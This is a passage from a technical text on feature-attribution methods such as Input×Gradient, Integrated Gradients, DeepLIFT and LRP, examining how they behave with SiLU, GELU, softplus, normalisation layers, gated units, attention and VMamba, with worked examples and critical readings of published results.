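At $z = 1$, SiLU outputs 0.731, but $z\,g'(z)$ is 0.928. At $z = -2$, it outputs −0.238, but $z\,g'(z)$ is +0.182, which has the wrong sign. The signs differ wherever SiLU slopes downward, which is at $z$ below about −1.28. GELU has the same problem at $z = -2$, where it outputs −0.046 and the product is +0.170.

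The errors can compound with depth. In a chain of ten SiLU units, with weights set so that each unit's weighted input is 1, the last unit outputs 0.73, but Input×Gradient gives the chain's input a score of 7.9. IG from a baseline of zero gives 0.73, because its completeness doesn't depend on the activation function.

Guided backpropagation has a different problem, because its definition refers to ReLU. It passes the gradient backward through the network but sets it to zero at a ReLU if the ReLU's input was negative or if the gradient is negative. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss inputs that lower the output. SiLU doesn't set all negative inputs to zero as ReLU does, so the programmer has to decide how to apply the rule.

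One option is to multiply the signal by SiLU's slope and discard negative signals, but the result depends on which step comes first. At $z = -2$ the slope is −0.091, so an incoming signal of 1 becomes −0.091 if the code discards negative signals before multiplying, and 0 if it discards them afterwards. With ReLU both orders give the same result, because the slope is never negative. A program that only looks for ReLU layers finds nothing to change in a SiLU network, so it returns the ordinary gradient.

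The z⁺ rule and Excitation Backprop assume that activations are never negative. SiLU's outputs can fall to about −0.28, and even such small negative values can bring the denominator in the z⁺ formula close to zero. Suppose a unit receives 0.25, −0.24 and −0.2 from SiLU units, with weights 1, 1 and −5. Its sum is $0.25 - 0.24 + 1 = 1.01$, nearly all of it from the third input. The z⁺ formula leaves out the third input because its weight is negative, and divides by $0.25 - 0.24 = 0.01$. The resulting scores are 25.25, −24.24 and 0, which add up to 1.01. The version that keeps positive products rather than positive weights gives 0.20, 0 and 0.81, which also add up to 1.01.

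Softplus avoids this failure because its outputs are always positive. But the derivation of the z⁺ rule relies on a nearby input at which the unit outputs exactly zero, and a softplus unit has no such input. A softplus unit with a sum of −1 still outputs 0.31, so it receives some of the score from the layer above, where a ReLU unit would receive none.

### Using the ratio of output to input

One repair is to stop using the slope. If a multiplier $c$ has to turn the unit's sum into its output, so that $c\,z = g(z)$, then

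$$c = \frac{g(z)}{z}$$

The identity rule uses this ratio as a fixed multiplier in the backward pass. It is called the identity rule because the activation function's input receives the same score as its output. LRP programs that pass scores through activation functions unchanged already apply it. For ReLU, the ratio equals the slope, so the rule does not alter the backward pass.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) implements the identity rule with a small change to the network's code, given in its table of rules for transformers. GELU multiplies its input by $\Phi(z)$, and the changed code treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant when it computes gradients. For SiLU, the constant is $\sigma(z)$. Input×Gradient on the altered network then gives the identity rule's scores, and the network's output stays the same.

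For GELU and SiLU, the multiplier $g(z)/z$ is always between 0 and 1, so it can't become very large. The code should compute it directly as $\Phi(z)$ for GELU or $\sigma(z)$ for SiLU, because dividing $g(z)$ by $z$ fails at $z = 0$. Softplus outputs about 0.69 near zero, so its multiplier jumps from −69 at $z = -0.01$ to 70 at $z = 0.01$. The multiplier is also unstable near zero for the sigmoid and any other function that is nonzero at $z = 0$. LRP's ε limits the multiplier's size but absorbs some of the score.

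### Using differences from a reference

DeepLIFT's rescale rule uses the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta z$. Shrikumar and colleagues define it for any activation function with a single input, including tanh and the sigmoid, so GELU and SiLU need no new rule. When the unit's sum is zero on the reference input, the ratio for these two functions is the same as the identity rule's. Softplus outputs 0.69 at zero. With a reference of zero, subtracting the reference output removes this constant, so the multiplier at $z = 0.01$ is 0.50 instead of 70.

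The ratio becomes unreliable when $z$ is very close to its reference value, because both differences are then tiny. For softplus with a reference value of zero and $z$ at one millionth, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can change the ratio by about 12%. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the derivative instead in this case. This is harmless for a smooth function, because the ratio approaches the derivative as $z$ approaches its reference value.

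Functions that fall and then rise cause another difficulty. SiLU outputs −0.238 at both $z = -2$ and $z = -0.74$. If one is the unit's sum on the input and the other its sum on the reference, the ratio is zero and no score passes through the unit, even if several inputs changed a lot and their effects happened to cancel. The rescale rule applies the same ratio to all of a unit's inputs, whatever the sign of their contributions.

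Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule as an alternative to the rescale rule for cases such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the rescale rule gives the whole score to the smaller input. RevealCancel treats positive and negative contributions separately. It adds the two groups in both orders and averages each group's effect. With one contribution of each sign, this gives the Shapley values.

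The table compares the repairs on a SiLU unit with weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias. All references and baselines are zero.

| Method | Input (1, 1): sum 1, output 0.731 | Input (1, 4): sum −2, output −0.238 |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 1.855, −0.928 | −0.182, 0.363 |
| Identity rule, DeepLIFT rescale rule, IG | 1.462, −0.731 | 0.238, −0.477 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 1.381, −0.650 | 0.798, −1.036 |
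| Occlusion | 1.000, −1.031 | −0.166, −2.000 |

The repaired methods' scores add up to the output in both columns, but a score can still have the wrong sign. In the right-hand column, setting $x_1$ to zero raises the output from −0.238 to −0.072, so $x_1$ lowers the output at this point. Only Input×Gradient and occlusion give it a negative score. However, Input×Gradient gives $x_2$ a positive score, even though removing $x_2$ would raise the output to 1.762.

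The identity rule loses information about small changes because it holds the multiplier fixed, although the multiplier actually changes with the input. For inputs below −1.28, this reverses the direction of the effect. With SiLU, the ε-rule no longer matches the gradient, so it also loses implementation invariance, which DeepLIFT lacks even with ReLU. The ordinary gradient is better for finding out what a slight change to the input would do, even though its products with the input don't add up to the output.

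### Does the identity rule help in real networks?

The best available numbers come from language models and concern components inside the model rather than input words. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with the one from a second prompt, and measures the change in output. It is accurate but slow, because each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each activation difference by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching, which uses LRP's multipliers instead of the gradient.

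Both estimates were compared with true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, a GELU network, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for the LRP estimate. LRP also did better across the other seven models, which came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma families, although the gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers.

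However, this comparison doesn't isolate the identity rule, because the LRP version also changes how other components are treated. In GPT-2, these are layer normalisation and attention. In models with gated units such as SwiGLU, which multiply two signals, the treatment of the product changes too. Layer normalisation may account for much of the gain. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite Neel Nanda's suggestion that it is a main reason gradient estimates fail in the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer layer adds its output. A direct test would switch only the GELU rule, between GELU's slope and $\Phi(z)$, and keep the other rules fixed.

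LRP had a smaller advantage in a second experiment, in which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP and IG to find the internal features that make verbs agree with their subjects in the small model Pythia-70M. The two methods selected features that explained the model's behaviour about equally well. LRP's advantage was mainly speed, because IG needed ten steps per explanation. Someone with one network and a few inputs to explain can use IG to avoid choosing an activation rule.

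### Do smooth activation functions make explanations more stable?

Smooth activation functions break rules written for ReLU, but they might still produce networks that are easier to explain, because they avoid ReLU's sudden change of slope. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. When the input rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises only from 0 to 0.1, but the Input×Gradient score jumps from 0 to 10.1. With softplus in place of ReLU, the score rises from 4.7 to 5.3.

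Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog given to VGG-16, a ReLU network. A person would hardly notice the change, and the network's output stayed almost the same, but the explanation became that of a cat photograph. They repeated this with 100 images for each of six methods, including IG and LRP with the z⁺ rule, and every image kept its original classification. Results were comparable for ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

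Their explanation involves curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient turns as the input changes. They use a softplus with an adjustable sharpness β:

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

A large β gives a curve close to ReLU, and a small β gives a gentler bend. Let $h(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, if the gradient does not get too close to zero,

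$$\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(x, x')$$

where $C$ depends on the network's weights and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along which the output stays constant. Halving β therefore halves the most that the explanation can change, if the weights stay the same. The bound doesn't guarantee stability between images that merely look alike, because the path along the surface of constant output can be much longer than the straight line between them.

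"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proposes replacing ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, only while computing the explanation. For images that had been manipulated to change their explanation maps, this largely restored the original maps, both for the gradient and for LRP. The method resembles SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and for a single unit the two are equivalent if the noise has a particular distribution. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

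But the map now describes a different network. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows how the difference can grow with depth. Ten ReLUs in a row leave an input of 0 unchanged, but ten softplus functions turn it into $\log(11)/\beta$, which is 2.4 for β = 1 and 24 for β = 0.1. The paper's solution is a centred softplus, which subtracts $\log(2)/\beta$ so that the function is zero at zero. Centring also removes the explosion in the identity rule, since the ratio near zero becomes ½. But the centred function takes negative values, as low as −0.69 for β = 1, so the z⁺ rule no longer suits it. Anyone who replaces activation functions to produce an explanation should at least check that the altered network still gives similar outputs.

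### Training with a smooth activation function

Training with softplus from the start avoids the mismatch between the explained network and the one in use. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network this way on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to the test images and measured how well the gradient maps from before and after correlated. They also varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The table shows results for the strongest noise in their main experiments.

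| Activation function | Weight decay | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.0005 | 88.76% | 0.53 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0005 | 86.80% | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 0.0005 | 85.36% | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 0.005 | 86.10% | 0.62 |

Smoother activation functions gave more stable maps, but the larger gains reduced accuracy by two or three points. In the last row, a ReLU network with stronger weight decay was almost as stable as the softplus network with β = 1, and slightly less accurate. Penalising curvature directly during training had a larger effect. For softplus with β = 10 and no weight decay, it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.73 without reducing accuracy.

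A small β doesn't guarantee a smooth network, because the weights can compensate for it:

$$\frac{1}{\beta_1}\log(1+e^{\beta_1 z}) = \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\cdot\frac{1}{\beta_2}\log\big(1+e^{\beta_2(\beta_1/\beta_2)z}\big)$$

Rescaling the weights and biases can turn a network with β = 1 into one with β = 10 that computes exactly the same function and so has the same gradient maps. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ordinary training didn't rescale the weights this way, since their sizes stayed similar whatever the value of β. The gain therefore depends on which networks training tends to find, so other architectures or training settings could give a different result.

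The experiments didn't include GELU or SiLU, but the bound covers any activation function whose first and second derivatives are bounded. The largest second derivative is β/4 for softplus, 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU. By this measure, SiLU is equivalent to softplus with β = 2, and GELU to softplus with β of about 3.2. In the table, those β values fall between the rows with correlations of 0.53 and 0.63, so both functions could plausibly give a modest gain over ReLU. However, unlike softplus, both have slopes slightly above 1 in places, which loosens the bound as the network gets deeper.

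### A stable map can still be wrong

Stability means that similar inputs get similar maps. A method can achieve this by ignoring the network, so stability doesn't imply faithfulness. In Dombrowski and colleagues' ReLU network without weight decay, the correlation after adding noise was 0.32 for the gradient, 0.53 for IG, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP with the z⁺ rule. Changing the method thus affected stability far more than changing the activation function did. But *When Explanations Lie* found that guided backpropagation and many LRP rules produce maps that hardly depend on the network's later layers, which will be part of the reason those maps are stable.

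Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, also tried to measure faithfulness, using infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict for a perturbation and the actual change. In an Inception image classifier, replacing ReLU with softplus considerably lowered the infidelity of IG's maps. So did replacing max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each region, with a smooth equivalent. They conclude that smoothing makes explanations more trustworthy.

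There is good reason to expect some improvement, because a gradient predicts the effect of a perturbation better when the function bends less. But infidelity depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all outputs and scores by 10 multiplies infidelity by 100. In Kokhlikyan and colleagues' own results, replacing the trained final layer with random weights reduced IG's average infidelity over ten images from 2.84 to 0.06, although the network could no longer classify anything. The random layer probably produced smaller outputs. Lower infidelity after a change of activation function is therefore weak evidence of more faithful maps, unless the outputs have a similar scale before and after.

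More recent evidence comes from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, follows a path from the baseline as IG does. At each step, it divides the change in output among the features according to these weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\partial f/\partial x_i)^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\partial f/\partial x_k)^2/\tau\big)}$$

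Myana and colleagues' stability theorem requires a gradient without jumps, but ReLU's gradient jumps at zero. They extend the theorem to ReLU by analysing a smoothed copy of the network, but the bound on how fast the copy's gradient can change grows without limit as the copy approaches the original.

They also measured stability directly, applying 50 random perturbations to each of 100 ImageNet images. The table gives their relative measure, which is the largest proportional change in the map divided by the proportional change in the image. Lower values mean more stable maps.

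| Network | Activation function | IG | ERIG | IG divided by ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 1.07 | 28 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU, with some smooth blocks | 23.1 | 2.20 | 11 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 18.8 | 1.27 | 15 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 134.2 | 1.60 | 84 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 4.95 | 4 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 0.76 | 56 |

Myana and colleagues conclude that the gains are as large on ReLU networks as on smooth ones, and the last column is consistent with that. This doesn't contradict the argument about curvature, because the gains compare two methods on the same network rather than two activation functions. The IG column is more relevant, and by that measure IG was no less stable on the two ReLU networks than on the other four. By another of their measures, which uses the absolute change in the map, IG was least stable on those two. The six networks also differ in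 architecture and training, so neither measure isolates the effect of the activation function. The small CIFAR-10 networks remain the better evidence, and they suggest a real but moderate benefit.

ERIG also shows that making scores more stable can remove information. For the linear function $2x_1 - x_2$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $(1, 1)$, the contributions are 2 and −1. With τ = 3, the setting that Myana and colleagues recommend, ERIG gives 0.73 and 0.27, so the input that lowers the output gets a positive score. With τ = 300, it gives 0.50 to each. On ImageNet, ERIG's average lead over the best competing method in ranking pixels was only 0.44%, while its average improvement in stability was about 55 times. Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

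## Layer normalisation, gates and attention

At inference, batch normalisation and activation functions treat each unit separately, but transformers also use operations that combine several input-dependent signals. Layer normalisation divides a token's features by a number computed from those features, a gate multiplies one signal by another, and attention does both. The original LRP rules don't cover these operations, and Input×Gradient gives attributions whose totals are too small or too large.

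### Why layer normalisation cannot be merged away

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) takes the vector of $n$ features that represents one token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use instead, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square $r$:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k x_k^2 + \delta}$$

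Here $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale and δ is the same kind of small constant as in batch normalisation.

Batch normalisation stores its statistics during training, but LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute theirs afresh for every token. With a scale of 1, RMSNorm turns $(3, 4)$ into $(0.849, 1.131)$, and it gives practically the same result for $(6, 8)$ and $(30, 40)$. A layer with fixed weights and biases can't cancel the scale of every input in this way unless it ignores the input. An engineer can still merge the learned scale and shift into the next layer. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean is also linear, but the division is not, so it has to remain a separate step.

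The table shows how several methods score the first output, 0.849, at $(3, 4)$.

| Method | $x_1 = 3$ | $x_2 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Hold the denominator fixed | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| IG from zero, with δ = 0.000001 | 5.12 | −4.27 | 0.849 |
| Occlusion with zeros | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

The Input×Gradient scores would sum to zero for any other input as well. RMSNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so $f(cx) = f(x)$ for any positive $c$ (leaving out δ). Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

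$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

When a network computes an output from a normalised vector alone, the Input×Gradient scores of the vector before normalisation sum to almost zero. Many language models normalise a token's vector just before the layer that predicts the next word, so the scores of that vector sum to almost zero whatever the model predicts.

The usual fix is to treat the denominator as a constant in the backward pass. Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed this for LayerNorm in 2022, after showing that with a variance of 1 and a δ of one millionth, a linear approximation at the current input assigns all but about a millionth of the score to a hidden bias. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues derived the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition by approximating the layer at zero instead of at the current input.

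Holding the denominator fixed restores the total but gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though $x_2$ lowers the first output by 0.566. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise that output from 0.849 to 1.414.

IG has a different problem. Along the path from zero to $(3, 4)$, the output rises to 0.849 very close to zero, where the gradients are enormous, and then stays at that value. The two scores are therefore large and nearly cancel. They also depend on δ, changing to 4.49 and −3.65 if δ is ten times larger. With 20 steps, the summation formula misses the rise and gives 1.95 and −1.95, so checking the total would catch the error. This matters for language models that encode word position inside attention, because they add nothing to a token's vector before the first normalisation. A baseline that replaces every token's vector with zeros, as Sundararajan and colleagues use for text, therefore gives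 that normalisation an input of exactly zero. A baseline of real tokens, such as padding, is safer.

### Gates count twice

Many language models contain gated units such as SwiGLU, which multiplies one weighted sum by the SiLU of another. This multiplication can make Input×Gradient scores larger than the output they are meant to explain. For example, a simpler unit that multiplies $2x$ by $3x$ outputs $6x^2$, which is 6 at $x = 1$. The slope there is 12, so Input×Gradient gives a score of 12, twice the output.

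The derivation for RMSNorm explains this too. If multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x)$$

A normalisation layer has $k = 0$, a ReLU network without biases has $k = 1$, and a product of two signals has $k = 2$. The three-factor product from the box example has $k = 3$, which is why its Input×Gradient scores added up to 72 instead of 24. In a chain of ten units that each square their input, $k$ is 1,024. Real transformers limit this growth with normalisation and residual connections, but their Input×Gradient totals still have no simple relation to the output.

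Either of two rules corrects the total. The first splits the score equally between the two factors, and the second holds one factor fixed and gives the whole score to the remaining one. Both give $x$ a score of 6 for the unit above. The results differ when the factors come from different inputs. If a feature has the value 4 and a gate multiplies it by 0.5, the output is 2. The equal split gives 1 to the feature and 1 to the gate, while holding the gate fixed gives the feature 2 and the gate 0.

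In EfficientNet, each gate depends on an average over the whole image, so splitting the score equally between the gate and the feature it scales would send half the score back through that average and spread it over the background. Holding the gate fixed keeps the score at the feature's location, which suits a user who wants to locate the evidence. But it can't show which part of the input opened the gate.

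### Attention is two products with a softmax between them

In attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a logit, the number that softmax turns into an attention weight:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $O$ is the output.

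Suppose a token's query gives logits of 1.792 for token A and 0.693 for token B. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If A's value is 4 and B's is 0, the output is 3.

| Treatment | Token A | Token B | Querying token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 4.344 | −0.520 | 0.824 | 4.648 |
| AttnLRP | 1.836 | −0.130 | 0.206 | 1.912 |
| Hold the attention weights fixed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
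| Mask one token and rerun | 3 | −1 | – | – |

B contributes nothing through its value, but it takes a quarter of the attention away from A. If B were masked out, A would get all the attention and the output would rise to 4. A method that holds the attention weights fixed can't detect this effect. AttnLRP gives B a small negative score, but only 1.912 of the original relevance of 3 reaches the tokens.

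AttnLRP loses the rest in the softmax, which it approximates by a straight line at the current logits:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_j R_{A_j}\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is a logit, $R_{z_i}$ is its score, and $A_i$ is the resulting weight. Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss because softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ even when all the logits are zero. They regard this default as a hidden bias that should keep a share of the score.

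Three methods for transformers combine these rules differently. Ali and colleagues introduced conservative propagation (CP-LRP) in 2022, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching (RelP) on GELU networks.

| Operation | CP-LRP (2022) | AttnLRP (2024) | RelP (2025) | Why it needs a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | Hold the denominator fixed | The same | The same | Input×Gradient scores sum to almost zero |
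| Attention weights times values | Hold the weights fixed | Split equally | Hold the weights fixed | The product counts twice |
| Softmax | No score passes through | Straight-line approximation | No score passes through | Its output is not zero when its inputs are |
| Queries times keys | No score arrives | Split equally | No score arrives | The product counts twice |

For gated units, both AttnLRP and RelP split the score equally between the two factors being multiplied. In code, RelP replaces the product with half of itself plus half of a copy treated as a constant, which leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. For linear layers, Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule in language models but the γ-rule in vision transformers, because the attribution maps are much noisier there.

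RelP improved on gradients less at attention outputs than at feed-forward layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that analysing the gradients in attention more closely and choosing rules more carefully could help. Holding the attention weights fixed may be too crude, as it was for token B.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes fixing the attention weights as a way to explain the network given the attention pattern it produced. Its tests on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 provide some evidence in favour of this approach. A rule that fixes the weights had a localisation score of 0.711, compared with 0.624 when ordinary gradients passed through the attention block.

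### When LRP disagrees with removing a word

You and colleagues compared LRP with leave-one-out importance, which is occlusion applied to one token at a time. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, to classify single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and full-length reviews (IMDB). They then masked each token in turn and correlated the changes in output with each method's scores.

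They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the lowest-scoring and once with the highest-scoring. The difference between the two results, called separation in the table, is large if the method ranks the tokens well.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: separation | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
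| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You and colleagues trace the disagreement to two sources, one of which is the way the network groups its products. In their small attention network without softmax, AttnLRP's scores for the two equivalent groupings correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

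The other source is AttnLRP's softmax rule. When all the logits are equal, softmax spreads attention evenly by default, and LRP may count this default as evidence for every token. When the logits are large but similar, removing a token can change the output far more than an estimate based on the local slope. Blocking the score at the softmax in one layer at a time helped most around layers 6 and 10.

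CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values the whole score instead of half, so comparing it with AttnLRP doesn't fully separate the effects of the two changes. A version that skipped the softmax but kept the equal split would show which change matters.

Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard for long texts. On IMDB its separation was less than half that of either LRP method, so LRP's ranking was better at finding the words that jointly support a prediction. A long review often expresses the same opinion several times, so removing any one of the words that express it changes little. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that LRP is wrong.

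IG's correlations may be poor partly because You et al. rescaled every map to sum to one before correlating, which reverses all the signs in a map whose total is negative. Their results also come from only BERT and one very small network. They suggest treating a whole attention block as a single unit, much as merging does for batch normalisation, but they haven't built a rule that does this.

### Four rules for many vision transformers

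LRP's developers have usually written new rules for each new architecture. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary for vision transformers, because recent designs mostly rearrange the same few operations. Their method, HiLRP, sorts every module in the network into four kinds and applies one rule to each kind.

| Kind of operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Weighted sums, convolutions, pooling | γ-rule |
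| Product of two signals | Queries times keys, attention weights times values | Hold one factor fixed |
| Normalisation or gating | LayerNorm, softmax, sigmoid gates | Hold the denominator or the gate fixed |
| Rearrangement | Reshaping, cutting the image into windows, shifting the windows | Return each score to the position its value came from |

If each operation passes on the same total it receives, so does any chain of these operations, in any order. For example, the Swin transformer lowers its resolution by joining the vectors of four neighbouring patches and applying a weight matrix. HiLRP treats this as a rearrangement followed by a linear map, so it needs no special rule.

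HiLRP runs the network once forward and once backward with modified gradients. Before the backward pass, the software checks that every normalisation layer uses its rule, and stops if one doesn't. This check is necessary because timm, a widely used library of image models, defines several variants of LayerNorm, and a change to the parent class doesn't affect all of them. A single missed layer produces no error but makes the scores of each token sum to exactly zero, as in the $(3, 4)$ example.

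Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on 10 architectures, but gave no HiLRP score for the two that were convolutional networks. The table covers HiLRP and four of the other methods. It shows how often the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object, over 100 images per network.

| Network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | LIME | AttnLRP | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
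| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Swin | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The abstract reports 0.97 for HiLRP on EfficientViT against 0.55 for "competing methods", but the 0.55 is Grad-CAM's score on EfficientViT-B2. AttnLRP reached 0.93 and SmoothGrad 0.92 on the same network, and with 100 images a gap of four or five points could easily be chance.

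HiLRP has the highest average pointing accuracy over the eight transformers, 0.91, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP. Nishankar and colleagues also claim that it varies least between architectures, but in their own table LIME varies less, from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.70 to 0.98 for HiLRP. Pointing accuracy is also an easy test on these images, because the objects are large and central. A fixed blob in the middle of every picture, regardless of content, does very well.

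Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five networks by using raw gradients wherever it had no rule. On Swin, the pixel scores added up to 3.08 times the output. On the other four networks they added up to zero, although AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of images. A user who looked only at the heatmaps would not notice that the totals were wrong. Part of the error is avoidable, because programmers could apply AttnLRP's existing LayerNorm rule to the additional normalisation layers.

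HiLRP's own pixel scores add up to only part of the output, from 0.13 of it on EfficientViT-B1 to 0.77 on Swin. Nishankar and colleagues prove that their rules preserve the total between tokens, apart from the effects of biases and the stabiliser. They attribute the rest of the gap to the γ-rule in the convolutions and in the first layer, which turns pixels into tokens. The gap makes HiLRP unsuitable for dividing a numerical output among pixels, though it may still rank them well.

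A test on 50 images compared the ranking with Shapley values for image segments. HiLRP's rank correlation was 0.53 on both Swin and PVT and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM scored 0.52 on Swin but only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. SmoothGrad scored 0.32 on EfficientViT-B2, where its error margin overlaps with HiLRP's (both are about 0.06). The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the most similar competing method.

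HiLRP also holds the attention weights fixed. In an ablation, this preserved 0.82 of the total relevance, compared with 0.29 under AttnLRP's softmax rule. On ViT-B, however, AttnLRP's rule located objects better.

### What a new kind of operation requires

State-space models mix information between tokens without attention, and Nishankar and colleagues say that HiLRP would need a fifth rule for them. In *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Kakati and Puhan (2026) worked out rules for one such model, the image classifier VMamba.

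VMamba reads the patches of an image one after another, in four different orders, and keeps a running state $h$. At step $t$,

$$h_t = e^{\tau_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \tau_t u_t B_t$$

The first term keeps part of the old state, with $A$ fixed after training, and the second adds the new input $u_t$. The network computes the step size $\tau_t$ and the factor $B_t$ from the input, so each new input enters the state as a product of three signals. The step size also controls how much of the old state is kept.

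MambaLRP, an earlier method, holds $\tau_t$ and $B_t$ fixed, along with the factor that reads out the state. The recurrence then becomes a weighted sum. MambaLIFT instead gives every factor a share. Like DeepLIFT, it explains the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference. For a product $ab$ with reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, the share of $a$ is

$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

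The rule for three factors also splits each joint change equally among the factors involved. For the box measured from a unit cube, it gives 5.5, 8 and 9.5, the same as IG. Because it treats the three factors alike, it avoids the problem of grouping them into pairs.

Kakati and Puhan needed more than this one rule. The carried-over state is a product that repeats at every step, and for the factor $e^{\tau_t A}$ they use the midpoint between its reference and actual values. The step size affects the state in two ways, so the software has to add both contributions before passing the score further back.

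They also replaced the LayerNorm rule with one that lets the denominator change. For RMSNorm with a reference of $(3, 0)$ and an input of $(3, 4)$, the same approach gives $x_2$ a score of −0.566 for the first output. This is exactly the effect of $x_2$, which a fixed denominator would score as zero.

This detail made little difference to the ranking of pixels. On 1,000 test images, Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the average colour, once from the lowest-scoring up and once from the highest-scoring down, and measured the separation between the two results. On the smaller VMamba, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88. On the larger one, the scores were 3.81 and 3.72. When they replaced the pixels with a blurred version of the image, the two methods performed about equally well.

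Even MambaLIFT's lead on the smaller network seems to come mainly from the choice of reference. MambaLIFT normally averages over four random-noise references. With a single average-colour reference, it scored at most 3.83 on the images used for tuning, while MambaLRP reached 3.85. The γ-rule in the convolutional layers mattered far more than the treatment of the state. MambaLRP scored only 1.89 without that rule.

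MambaLIFT is also slow. It takes at least 3.2 seconds per image on the smaller network, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, partly because it uses higher numerical precision.

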